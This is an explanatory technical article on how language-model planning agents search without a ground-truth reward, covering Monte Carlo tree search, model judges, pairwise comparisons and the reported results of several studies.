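# Planning by language-model agents without a ground-truth reward

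## What does a planning agent use a reward for?

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model chooses the actions. The program shows the model a description of the current situation, such as a web page or the output of a test run. The model replies with an action, and the program carries it out and shows the model the result. The full sequence of actions and observations in one attempt is called a trajectory. Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) built such agents for websites in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*. The agents' actions include clicking, typing, scrolling and going back, and a typical task is to find the cheapest red Toyota under 2,000 dollars.

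A language-model agent's plan is a sequence of choices. If the agent makes them one at a time and never looks back, errors pile up, because a wrong click at the third step leaves it on the wrong page for the fourth. The usual remedy is search, in which the agent tries several continuations and looks at where each one leads before committing. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that language agents have mostly searched while in use, with the model's weights fixed.

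Besides strings of clicks, an agent can search over partial chains of reasoning, which the model extends, or complete solutions, which the model rewrites. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods of both kinds. A candidate is anything a search may choose. When the model revises or continues a candidate, the original is the parent and the result is the child. A branch is a candidate together with everything that descends from it.

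An agent benefits from trying several continuations only if it can tell which of them went well. Most of the literature assumes that a ground-truth reward is available for this, meaning a score that reflects real success and comes from an answer key, a set of tests or the environment itself. The rules provide one in chess and Go. Every task in the benchmarks that Koh and colleagues used comes with a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Tasks outside a benchmark usually have no such function. For example, someone who asks an agent to compare insurance policies has not written a test for the right answer, and often could not write one.

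### Monte Carlo tree search on a very small tree

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a clear example of how a planning agent uses a reward. Rémi Coulom introduced it in 2006 for playing Go, and researchers have since adapted it to language models. It repeats four steps for as long as time allows.

1. Selection: start at the root of the tree and walk down, choosing a child at each node, until reaching a node that has a child not yet in the tree.
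2. Expansion: add that child.
3. Playout: from the new node, play on to the end of the game (at random, in the original version) and read off the result.
4. Backpropagation: go back up the same path, adding one visit to every node on it, and one win as well if the playout ended in a win.

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) gives an example small enough to follow by hand. The root has two moves, *a* and *b*. Move *a* leads to *c* and *d*, which are both wins, while the playout below *b* ends in a loss. The last three columns show wins over visits.

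| Iteration | Selection scores | Node added | Playout | *a* | *b* | Root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | *a* | win | 1/1 | – | 1/1 |
| 2 | none yet | *b* | loss | 1/1 | 0/1 | 1/2 |
| 3 | *a* 1.83, *b* 0.83 | *c* | win | 2/2 | 0/1 | 2/3 |
| 4 | *a* 1.74, *b* 1.05 | *d* | win | 3/3 | 0/1 | 3/4 |

The selection scores come from the UCT rule, which applies an upper confidence bound (UCB) at every node of the tree. For a child *j* the score is

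$$\mathrm{UCT}(j) = \frac{w_j}{n_j} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_j}}$$

where $w_j$ is the child's wins, $n_j$ its visits, $n$ the visits to its parent, and $C$ a constant that the user sets (here 1). The search goes to the child with the highest sum. The fraction on the left is the value term, which favours moves that have done well. The square root is the exploration term, which favours moves that the search has hardly tried.

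At the third iteration both moves have one visit, so their exploration terms are equal, at 0.83, and the rule picks *a* because its playout won. At the fourth, *a* scores 1 + √(ln 3 / 2), or 1.74. (Plaat prints 1.63, which does not match the formula.) The score of *b* has risen from 0.83 to 1.05 without a new visit, because the logarithm grows with every visit to the parent. One lost playout is weak evidence against *b*, and the rule allows for that by eventually trying it again. Even if every playout below *a* won, *b* would get its second visit at the eleventh iteration, when its score of 1.52 would pass the 1.51 of *a*.

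When time runs out, MCTS returns the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest win rate. A high win rate may come from only two or three lucky playouts, but a move accumulates the most visits only if it keeps winning.

The value term and the exploration bonus have to be of comparable size. *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2018) gives the plain UCB rule as an average payoff plus a bonus, assuming that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Game results fit that range by construction. If some other evaluator scores every candidate between 0.70 and 0.75, the value term barely matters for a long while, and the search spreads its visits almost evenly.

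Language-model versions keep nearly all of this procedure. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with no opponent, in which the model proposes the new children and an estimate of future reward replaces the win rate. Whatever replaces a win must still be a number that makes sense when averaged.

### Six jobs for one number

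A planning agent uses a reward to guide its search on one problem and then discards it, whereas rewards in reinforcement learning make lasting changes to the model's weights. Within that search, the agent may use a single number for as many as six purposes: ranking siblings, comparing distant branches, averaging over uncertain outcomes, deciding where to spend effort, deciding when to stop, and choosing the one candidate to return (final selection).

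Ranking siblings in a search tree is the least demanding use of a reward. Siblings start from the same situation and differ by one choice, and the search needs only their order, not a measure of how good each one is on its own.

Pages on distant branches are harder to compare. The search that Koh and colleagues designed keeps a queue of web pages that the agent has reached but not yet explored further, and it always takes the highest-scoring page next, from anywhere in the tree. A listing three clicks into one category can compete with a results page at the end of another route. The scores come from separate calls to a model that saw different histories, so they have to mean the same thing each time. An absolute score, which rates one candidate on its own, is meant to be comparable in this way with the score of any other candidate. The method relies on scores more between branches than within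 them. To reduce backtracking, it puts new siblings into the queue with their parent's score, so siblings tie until the search visits them.

An agent that averages rewards needs to know their amounts as well as their order. Plaat gives an example with two slot machines. One pays 10 dollars with probability 0.1 and the other pays 1,000 dollars with probability 0.002, so a play is worth 1 dollar on average at the first machine and 2 dollars at the second. After fifty plays of each, the first has almost certainly paid something, while the second has about a 90% chance of having paid nothing. A gambler who recorded only which machine did better in each round would settle on the wrong one. Websites are less random than slot machines, and Koh and colleagues treat theirs as deterministic, but much of a language agent's uncertainty comes from the evaluation. They therefore average scores over several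 chains of reasoning by the evaluating model, because a single chain gives a cruder number. The 2026 survey by Wei and colleagues recommends passing the average up the search tree for mathematics, where values are noisy, but the maximum for code, where a test either passes or fails and one working program is enough.

The candidate that looks best now may not be the one most worth developing. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the expected best reward from *N* further attempts at completing it. Suppose one partial answer always leads to completions with a reward of 0.6, while another leads to 0.9 one time in five and to 0.1 otherwise. For a single attempt, the first is better, because the second averages 0.26. If the agent makes ten attempts and keeps the best, the second has an expected reward of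 about 0.81. Parent selection, the choice of which existing candidate to develop next, can therefore depend on the spread of the rewards and the number of attempts left.

An agent also uses a reward to decide when to stop. The web agent stops searching when a page scores above a preset threshold or when it has examined twenty pages. The threshold requires an absolute score, because knowing that the newest candidate is better than the previous one does not show whether either works. The page limit needs no reward, but it will end some searches just before they reach the answer and let others continue long after they have found it.

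An agent can't recover from a mistake in final selection. A poor parent selection wastes about one iteration, and later iterations can make up for it, but a search that finds the right answer and returns a different one has failed. MCTS makes the final choice by visit count and the web agent by highest score. In both cases, the signal that guided the exploration also picks the result, so a consistent error in the evaluator will harm both the search and the final choice.

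### Feedback, from most demanding to least

Without a ground-truth reward, an agent has to use a weaker substitute for these purposes. The alternatives can be roughly ordered by how much they require of whoever supplies them.

A ground-truth reward is the hardest kind to provide, because someone has to have the correct answer or write a test. Tree search also has its best record with this kind of reward. According to the 2026 survey, reported gains from MCTS in mathematics and programming are routinely 10 to 40 per cent over the model's single most likely output, while search adds little to a strong baseline in open-ended writing, where nothing verifies the result.

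The next option is an absolute score from a model. Some systems train a dedicated evaluator. An outcome reward model scores finished answers, and a process reward model scores the steps along the way. These evaluators are often trained on labelled examples, in which case they still rely on ground truth, but during training. Other systems use a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare candidates. Koh and colleagues give a judge the task and the screenshots, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. Such a score can be used for all six jobs without changing the algorithm, which is convenient but makes it easy to forget that the score is only the model's estimate.

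A pairwise comparison only states which of two candidates is better, perhaps with a degree of preference or a tie. A list-wise comparison ranks several candidates at once. The argument for settling for comparisons is that they are easier to give reliably than scores. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, observe that users of search engines and recommendation systems naturally compare two alternatives but do not give calibrated scores, and Joppen and colleagues argue the same about people in general. Whether this argument about humans also holds for a language-model judge is an empirical question.

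At the lowest level, the agent gets no feedback. It can still generate candidates, vary them, notice which answers recur and look for situations it has not met before, but nothing evaluates what it finds.

Going down this order is easy. Anyone with two scores can throw away the numbers and keep the verdict, and Joppen and colleagues produced the comparisons for their experiments in just this way. Going back up takes an assumption, and the most common one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each candidate has a hidden quality *r*, and that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference. In the notation of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, slightly simplified,

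$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

If three plans have qualities 2, 1 and 0, the first beats the second 73 per cent of the time, the second beats the third equally often, and the first beats the third 88 per cent of the time. The list-wise version, the Plackett-Luce model, gives the first plan a 67 per cent chance of ranking first of the three. In practice one runs the calculation backwards, inferring a quality gap of one unit from a win rate of 73 per cent.

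Win rates depend only on the gaps between qualities, however. Qualities of 102, 101 and 100 would produce the same win rates as 2, 1 and 0. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the parameters of their reward function to sum to zero, so that the data identify a single answer. The recovered numbers have an order and a spacing, but no point on the scale means "this works". This limit, one of several on what a search can learn from comparisons, matters when the agent has to decide whether to stop.

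The model also can't represent some verdicts that real judges sometimes give. Preferences are intransitive when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no numbers assigned to the three options can reproduce that cycle. Language models do produce such cycles. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), GPT-4o, the stronger of two judges, did so less often than Llama-3.1-8B.

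Without a hidden scale, "best" needs a definition, and two are common. A Condorcet winner beats every other candidate more often than not. A Borda winner has the highest Borda count, which is a candidate's average win rate against all the others. Akash, Gajane and Singh (2026) point out in *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* that a Borda winner always exists but a Condorcet winner may not, and that one standard dataset for ranking search results has no Condorcet winner.

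Even when a Condorcet winner exists, it can differ from the Borda winner. *Sparse Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives an example, worked out here for five candidates. Candidate *c* beats each of the other four 51 per cent of the time. Candidate *b* beats *c* 49 per cent of the time and the other three every time. The Condorcet winner is *c*, but its Borda count (its average win rate) is 0.51, while that of *b* is 0.87. A search that has to return one plan should prefer *b*, because *c* clears 50 per cent by only one percentage point, which a little noise in the judge could reverse.

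### What "preference" and "reward-free" mean

"Preference" here means the outcome of a comparison. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) uses the word in this sense for any qualitative verdict between two options, including the results of online matches between Xbox players. A verdict that one patch is more likely to compile than another is also a preference, even though it doesn't depend on anyone's taste.

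"Reward-free" here means that the search uses no ground-truth reward while it runs. The term has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where an agent explores an environment before anyone has specified a reward so that it can plan quickly once it has one.

Even in the first sense, the label needs checking, because a method can use ground truth before the search starts or after it ends. For example, Plaat reproduces experiments by Kuipers and colleagues in which MCTS simplified a large polynomial. The best value of the exploration constant *C* was about 0.4 with 300 iterations and between 0.7 and 1.2 with 3,000. The experimenters could identify these values because they could count the operations left in every result, which is a ground-truth reward for that task. Anyone who tunes *C* or a stopping threshold on labelled problems, or who runs a search to several lengths and reports the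 length that scored best on the test set, has also used the true reward, even if the search itself did not.

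## Can the model's own scores replace the true reward?

A model's own scores can replace part of the true reward. In the most direct measurement so far, a judge's scores improved a web agent about two thirds as much as the true reward did. How well this result transfers to other tasks depends on the judge's accuracy and on the information it is given before scoring. The older literature is a poor guide because some well-known planners that seem to rely on a model's own judgment also receive the true reward.

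### Four planners from 2023

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 both to extend partial solutions and to judge them. In the Game of 24, one of the paper's tasks, a player has to reach 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. Given a value prompt, GPT-4 judges whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24, answering "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The search samples this judgment three times per candidate and keeps the five best candidates at each step. For creative writing, where a passage is hard to rate on its own, a vote prompt has GPT-4 compare several candidates and choose the most promising.

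Without receiving any true reward, the search solved 74 per cent of 100 games, against 4 per cent for a single chain of reasoning. Yao and colleagues also tested a simple revise-and-retry loop as a baseline. They told it whether its equation was correct, but it still solved only 27 per cent.

Partial solutions in the Game of 24 can often be judged with a little mental arithmetic, but crosswords were harder. The search abandoned a branch whenever GPT-4 rated one of the remaining clues impossible to fill, and it returned the deepest board it had reached. It solved 4 of 20 puzzles. With an oracle picking the best board from each search, it would have solved 7, so in three puzzles the agent found the solution but returned a different board. GPT-4 also rejected correct boards that contained rare words, such as "agend", which it treated as a misspelling of "agenda".

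*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2023) uses MCTS, with one model, LLaMA-33B, proposing the actions, predicting their effects and evaluating them. The method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP), builds its reward from the model's own outputs, including the probability it gave to an action, how often its repeated answers agree, and the probability that it replies "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RAP's best reasoning path was right 48.6 per cent of the time. A majority vote over ten ordinary chains of reasoning reached 46.8 per cent, so the search added little.

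RAP gained far more in Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, where it solved 64 per cent of the problems while a single chain of reasoning solved almost none. The reward there includes a bonus for each goal condition that holds, and a very large one when they all hold. The task lists these conditions, so this reward comes close to a true one. But RAP checks the conditions against the model's prediction of where the blocks are, so a wrong prediction can also earn the bonus. Labels may also have influenced the design. Hao and colleagues chose the mix of rewards partly through exploratory experiments, and they preferred one rule for final selection because it often gave the best results.

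Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, let the agent act in an environment and had the judge rate each step after seeing its result. They combined this rating with a consistency score, which favours actions the model samples repeatedly. When an attempt ends, the environment returns a reward and the search passes it up the tree.

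On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, the search uses the true reward. The environment reports whether each answer is correct as soon as the agent gives it, and the search stops at the first correct one. Zhou and colleagues disclose this setup, which follows earlier work. Their result of 63 per cent is therefore the share of 100 questions that the agent answered correctly at least once in up to 50 attempts. A user without the answer key would not know which attempt to keep.

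The judge still mattered in that experiment. Without its ratings, the result fell to 37 per cent, about the same as repeated attempts with no tree (38 per cent). The true reward arrives only when an attempt ends, so by itself it gives little help in choosing individual steps.

The same method uses different rewards on other tasks. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the environment scores each purchase by how well it matches the request. For programming, the model writes its own tests, and the reward is the share of them that a program passes. The search does not use the true reward, because the real tests are run only after it has chosen a program. With GPT-3.5, this version solved 83.8 per cent of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 56.9 per cent for the same kind of agent without search.

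*PromptAgent* (2023) applies MCTS to the wording of a prompt. Each node is one version of the prompt. A model creates a child node by describing the errors the current version caused and rewriting the prompt to address them. The search uses labelled examples of the task both to find those errors and to score each version.

| Method and task | What the model contributes | True reward during the search |
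|---|---|---|
| Tree of Thoughts | Ratings of partial solutions, or votes between them | None |
| RAP, mathematics | Agreement between answers, self-evaluation | None |
| RAP, Blocksworld | Probability of each action, predicted positions | Goal conditions, checked on the predicted positions |
| Language Agent Tree Search, HotPotQA | Ratings of steps | Whether each answer is correct |
| Language Agent Tree Search, WebShop | Ratings of steps | The shop's score for each purchase |
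| Language Agent Tree Search, programming | Ratings of programs, self-written tests | None |
| *PromptAgent* | Descriptions of errors, new prompts | Results on labelled examples |

### The gap between a judge and the truth

Running the same search with the judge and then with the true reward shows how much performance is lost by relying on the judge. Koh and colleagues did this on 200 tasks from VisualWebArena, a benchmark built on copies of a shop, a forum and a classifieds site. The agent, GPT-4o working from screenshots, could look up to five actions ahead, with up to five options at each page. The judge rated each page as success (1), failure but on the right track (0.5) or failure (0), and the search used the average of several ratings.

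| Source of the scores | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No search | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one verdict | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller open model, average of 20 | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 | 37.0% |
| True reward | 43.5% |

Search with the best judge achieved 12.5 of the 19 points that search with the true reward gained over no search. Much of that improvement came from averaging. Averaging twenty verdicts from LLaVA worked slightly better than using one from GPT-4o, which suggests that much of the error in a single verdict is random. Averaging can't remove an error that the judge makes every time. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, since the remaining gap of 6.5 points amounts to 13 tasks.

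A judge that reliably recognised partial progress might do better than the 43.5 per cent achieved with the true reward. The true reward is only ever 1 or 0, so every page scores 0 until the agent reaches a successful one. The search can use it to decide when to stop and what to return, but not to choose among the pages it sees before then.

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, made a similar comparison for a different kind of search. They had a coding model rewrite a control program over 40 rounds. The program pushes a T-shaped block towards a goal, and the true reward is the fraction of the goal the block covers at the end. When a language-model judge with a fixed rubric decided which rewrites to keep, coverage averaged 0.620 over five runs. When a judge computed the coverage exactly from the visible positions, the average was 0.768.

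Bad final selection explains only about a fifth of that difference. Even the best programs from the rubric-guided runs, including those the judge passed over, averaged about 0.651. Most of the loss occurred because the judge's scores and comments led the coding model to write worse programs. The coding model did just as well (0.631) when it scored its own rewrites, so the separate judge brought no benefit in this case.

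### Why search needs a better judge than re-ranking does

The simplest way to use a judge is re-ranking, in which the model writes several complete answers and the judge picks one. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) examines how accurate a judge has to be before more elaborate methods are worth using. It compares re-ranking with iterative correction, which keeps revising the best answer, and with a tree search that builds a program piece by piece. The tasks were writing database queries for the Spider and Bird benchmarks and solving GSM8K problems with short Python programs. CodeLlama-13B wrote all the candidates.

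They began with simulated judges whose accuracy they could set. Each judge computes a candidate's true score *s* and returns it with probability τ. Otherwise it returns 1 − *s*, which makes right answers look wrong and vice versa. With τ at 0.8 or below, tree search did worse than both re-ranking and iterative correction. At 0.9 its results rose sharply and it began to overtake them. The often-quoted requirement of 90 per cent accuracy comes from this result. Iterative correction was usually no better than re-ranking until τ reached 1.

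Even a perfect judge didn't always make tree search worthwhile. With one, tree search reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on Spider, compared with 71.0 for re-ranking, but its lead on Bird, 29.3 to 27.0, could be chance. Tied scores were part of the problem, as they probably were on the websites. In 25 Bird cases, iterative correction succeeded where tree search failed, and in 12 of those, tree search had chosen wrongly between candidates with equal scores. These mistakes were especially common early in the search, when it hadn't yet found a correct query and every step scored 0.

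Chen and colleagues then tested real judges by giving each one pairs of programs, one correct and one incorrect, and counting how often the correct program got the higher score.

| Judge | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, shown the result of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

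GPT-4-Turbo met the threshold on school mathematics but fell well short of it on database queries. Chen and colleagues did not run the planners with this model because of the cost. The last row is more useful in practice. Running a query and showing the judge the first few rows of output helped more than switching to a much stronger model. This feedback is not a true reward, since a query can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

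Yet with this improved judge, which was 90 per cent accurate on Spider, tree search got 66.0 per cent of the queries right and re-ranking got 67.0. On Bird, tree search took about 263 seconds per problem and re-ranking took 18. So 90 per cent accuracy on a fixed set of pairs does not guarantee that tree search will beat re-ranking. A likely reason is that the simulated judge erred at random, whereas a real judge tends to favour particular kinds of wrong answer, and a search that follows its scores will keep finding them.

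Errors do more damage in a search than in re-ranking, for two reasons. The first is that a search gives the judge more chances to make them. Suppose a judge badly overrates one wrong candidate in ten, independently each time. If it re-ranks five wrong candidates, the chance that it badly overrates at least one is 41 per cent. If it scores fifty during a search, the chance is over 99 per cent.

The second reason is that the scores determine which partial programs the search expands next. If a wrong partial program gets a high score, tree search hardly explores the alternatives, so it may never generate the correct program. Re-ranking can't lose an answer this way because it generates all its candidates before scoring any of them.

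The failures that Chen and colleagues examined fit this account. On Spider, re-ranking got 37 queries right that iterative correction got wrong. The judge's errors caused 29 of these failures, and in 15 of those the agent had written the correct query, then replaced it with a wrong one that scored higher.

When CodeLlama-13B had to correct its own programs for mathematics problems, it often copied the old program and added explanations in ordinary English. The result no longer ran, but the added text shared words with the problem, and CodeLlama-13B, acting as judge, scored it higher. Accuracy was 10.2 per cent, compared with 39.7 per cent with re-ranking. Adding a check that the program runs raised accuracy to 42.2 per cent.

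All these judges date from 2023, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well the strongest models of 2026 judge. General progress in models doesn't show that their judging has improved, either. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) reports that larger models excel at generating candidates, but not at telling good ones from bad. Teng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, an open-weight model well behind the best. They compared its rubric scores with the true rewards on two sets of 500 shopping attempts and found rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.61, where 1 would mean identical order.

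How accurate the judge must be probably also differs between tasks. Koh and colleagues also tried re-ranking on their websites, with the same judge choosing among complete trajectories. Re-ranking levelled off at about 30 per cent, while tree search reached 37.0 per cent. Their judge made many mistakes, but it had a real web page to assess after every action. Half a database query gives a judge much less information, and Chen and colleagues had to have the model complete each partial program before the judge could score it.

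### Asking the judge easier questions

A judge may be more dependable if its questions are more specific. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, built their system MADE on this idea. A model first splits the user's request into requirements that can be checked with a yes or no. For a chart, the judge might check whether it is a scatter plot and whether it has a title, rather than whether it is good. The judge, GPT-4o, checks each candidate against the requirements and explains what is missing. The candidate's score is the share of requirements it meets. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes four candidates, then uses the judge's explanations to revise the better half in each of three further rounds.

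Zhao and colleagues report that MADE met 61.9 per cent of requirements on DevAI, a benchmark of software projects. They present this as a rise from 39.9 per cent, which is the score of a different system, GPT-Pilot. MADE's best first drafts already met 48.5 per cent, so the three rounds of search added 13.4 points.

Over the same rounds, the share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.6 to 1.8 per cent. That is a drop from two projects to one in a benchmark of 55, too small to count as a real decline, but the increase in requirements met clearly didn't produce more finished software. The score weights all requirements equally, so a search can raise it by meeting easy ones while the program still lacks something essential.

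Zhao and colleagues did not run the same search with a judge that gives a single overall score, so it is unclear how much the splitting contributed. They did show that the judge is consistent, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. Its scores hardly changed when it rated the same charts again with noise added to the images or with more randomness in its own output. The written explanations helped, since the average score on a chart-drawing benchmark fell from 59.9 to 54.3 without them. However, the judge agent also gave the final scores on that benchmark, so some of the improvement may reflect its preferences. For DevAI, Zhao and colleagues do not say who or what checked the requirements.

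MADE needs no labelled examples, but in addition to using a judge, it runs the code and discards any candidate that fails to produce a result. The list of requirements may help more than this check does. In the formal description of the method, the list is given in advance, but in the description of the system, a model writes it. DevAI comes with its own list, which is also the basis for grading. If the search used that list, it had access to the grading criteria, and a user with a vague request would first have to write such a list.

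### Building the judge from labelled tasks

Teng and colleagues use labels before the search begins. Their judge is a program that extracts facts from a trajectory, asks a language model for an assessment and then adjusts the score. They developed it on WebShop, using 500 attempts to buy clothes, each with a known true reward. A coding model rewrote the judge over 20 rounds to bring its scores closer to those rewards, and they used another 300 labelled attempts to choose which version to keep. The judge then stayed fixed while it guided the coding model in rewriting a shopping agent for other goods, such as garden products and electronics. The search used no true rewards from these new tasks.

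One purchase shows the kind of error that a learned judge corrects in the scores of a judge with a fixed rubric. A customer wanted an ivory and blue rug, 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet, for under 130 dollars. The agent bought an otherwise matching rug for 100 dollars that measured 2 feet by 8 feet. The true reward was 0.83. The judge with a fixed rubric detected the wrong size but also wrongly flagged the price, and gave 0.32. The learned judge also detected the wrong size, and gave 0.83.

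Starting from a basic agent, the search with the learned judge produced programs that earned an average reward of 0.792 on 500 tasks not used in the search, compared with 0.701 for the rubric judge. With the learned judge, 50.6 per cent of purchases met every condition, compared with 37.2 per cent with the rubric judge.

The learned judge's advantage may be real, but five runs per condition are too few to estimate its size. When Teng and colleagues ran a separate series of five searches with the learned judge under the same protocol, the average on unseen tasks was 0.687, slightly below the rubric judge's result in the first series.

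One test removed the language model from the learned judge and left only the code. On 300 clothing attempts not used to build the judge, the code's average error was 0.115, about the same as the complete judge's (0.117) and lower than the rubric judge's (0.158). The code evidently contained much of the shop's scoring rule, inferred from the labels. In the block-pushing task, the coding model worked out the exact rule in the first round, which gave Teng and colleagues a perfect judge.

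This explains why the judge still worked when the products changed, since the shop scores a rug by the same rule as a shirt. Teng and colleagues did not test the judge on tasks with a different scoring rule, where what it had learned could be misleading. Even under the same rule, it overrated a set of 15 purchases that deserved 0, giving them an average of 0.40, compared with 0.15 from the rubric judge.

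The 800 labelled attempts are easy to collect in a simulated shop that scores every purchase automatically. Someone who wants an agent to compare insurance policies would need hundreds of earlier comparisons, all scored by the standard that the new comparison has to meet.

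## What can comparisons tell a search, and what can they not?

A judge whose scores are unreliable may still be able to pick the better of two plans. Such comparisons are enough for a search that always continues from the best candidate it has, but a search needs more than comparisons if it averages over uncertain results, adds up rewards, weighs quality against the resources a plan uses, or stops at a fixed standard.

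### Searches that need only an order

To test whether a search method uses only the order of its scores, we can replace them with any other numbers in the same order and see whether the search still makes the same choices. The first four methods in this table pass this test.

| Method or decision | What it has to know |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N: write N complete answers and return the best | Which one is best |
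| Hill climbing: revise a candidate and keep the revision if it is better | Which of the two is better |
| Beam search: extend several candidates and keep the best few | Which few are best |
| Greedy best-first search: always extend the best candidate in the queue | Which one in the whole queue is best |
| Choosing between actions with uncertain results | How large the differences are |
| Adding up step rewards | How large the differences are, plus a zero point if trajectories differ in length |
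| Weighing quality against cost | How large the differences are, in the same unit as the cost |
| Stopping at a standard | Where the standard lies on the scale |

If the judge is consistent, a search needs a manageable number of comparisons. Best-of-N takes N − 1, and hill climbing takes one per revision. Inserting a new candidate into a sorted queue of 1,000 takes about ten, because each comparison halves the range of possible positions.

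The best evidence that an order is enough to guide a search comes from classical planning, where a program looks for actions that lead from a start state to a goal. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (Chrestien, Edelkamp et al., 2023) studies searches that keep a queue of states and choose the next one using a heuristic, a function that gives each state a number. Most earlier researchers trained the heuristic to estimate the remaining cost to the goal. The paper proves that the search doesn't need this estimate. It goes straight to the goal if, at every step, the state on the best path ranks ahead of everything else in the queue.

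Suppose the best path runs from the start through *s1* and *s2* to the goal. At first the queue holds *s1* and two wrong turns, and *s1* has to rank ahead of both. Then it holds *s2*, the two old wrong turns and two new ones, and *s2* has to rank ahead of all four. The search depends only on these six comparisons. It never has to compare *s1* with *s2*, because they are never in the queue together.

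Cost estimates can be exactly right for every state on the path and still mislead the search if a state off the path gets a lower estimate. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example in which greedy best-first search finds a plan in linear time with a learned ranking, but not with cost estimates that fit the training plan perfectly.

Chrestien and colleagues tested this in eight domains. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, greedy search solved 51 per cent of the six-box levels when guided by cost estimates and 71 per cent when guided by a ranking. Much of that gain came from richer training data, because the ranking was also trained on wrong turns next to the solution path. A ranking trained only on the path, as the cost estimates were, solved 56 per cent.

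These searches still use ground truth in two places. The rankings came from solved problems, including 20,000 Sokoban levels with plans from a solver, and the search checks every state it selects against the goal. A language-model agent without ground truth would have to get its rankings from a judge and would have no reliable way to tell whether it had reached the goal.

### Where the size of a difference matters

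Suppose action A yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, while action B always yields 3. A is worth more on average (4 versus 3), but if a judge compares one result from each, B wins 60 per cent of the time.

More comparisons of this kind do not help. A thousand verdicts would measure the 60 per cent win rate more precisely, but that rate would be the same if A's prize were 5 instead of 10. A would then average only 2, and B would be the right choice. The verdicts look the same in both cases, so the agent cannot use them to tell which case it is in, however it counts them.

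The agent has to ask the judge a different question, such as whether two runs of A total more than two runs of B. A wins that comparison whenever at least one of its runs pays, which happens 64 per cent of the time. With totals from 100 runs, A wins over 97 per cent of the time. But getting these totals requires adding up the results, so the judge is working with amounts again.

A verdict that states how much better one outcome is also works. A wins by 7 in 40 per cent of comparisons and loses by 3 in the rest, so its average lead is 1. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, call this amount a preference margin and define it as the utility one would trade to get one outcome rather than the other. Judging the margin is much more demanding than naming a winner.

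Language-model agents face this problem whenever the same choice can lead to different outcomes. For example, a model may complete one half-written program brilliantly four times in ten and ruin it otherwise, but reliably produce a mediocre version of another. A judge that sees one completion of each will usually prefer the mediocre one.

Some researchers prefer win rates to averages because the numbers behind an average are often arbitrary. Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use the example of a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. Assigning numbers to these outcomes means deciding how many cures make up for one death, which ranking them avoids. But their basic ordinal method would recommend any treatment that cures more than half of patients, even if it kills the rest.

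To fix this, they first compared treatments only by whether patients died, and used the full order only among treatments that did not differ significantly in deaths. In a simulation with 500 patients, about 84 died under the basic method at the setting that gave the highest average wellbeing, and about 80 died under a method based on averages. Under the two-stage method, between 2 and 33 died, depending on its setting. It worked because they had built in the rule that death outweighs everything else, which cannot be inferred from the order of the three outcomes.

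Adding up step rewards raises a further problem when trajectories differ in length. Suppose one trajectory has two steps worth 3 each and another has three steps worth 1 each, so the totals are 6 and 3. Adding 5 to the value of every step leaves the differences between steps unchanged, but the totals become 16 and 18, which reverses the order. Determining which trajectory is better therefore requires knowing what a step worth zero looks like, even if a judge reports every difference exactly.

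Costs cause trouble if the search adds them after the comparison. The A* algorithm ranks each state by the cost of reaching it plus the estimated cost still to come, so the two must be in the same unit. Chrestien and colleagues trained one ranking for greedy search and another for A*. On their largest mazes, greedy search solved 48 per cent with its own ranking, while A* solved 37 per cent with the greedy ranking and 49 per cent with its own. An agent can avoid this mismatch by asking the judge to compare plans with their costs included, but the judge then has to weigh those costs itself.

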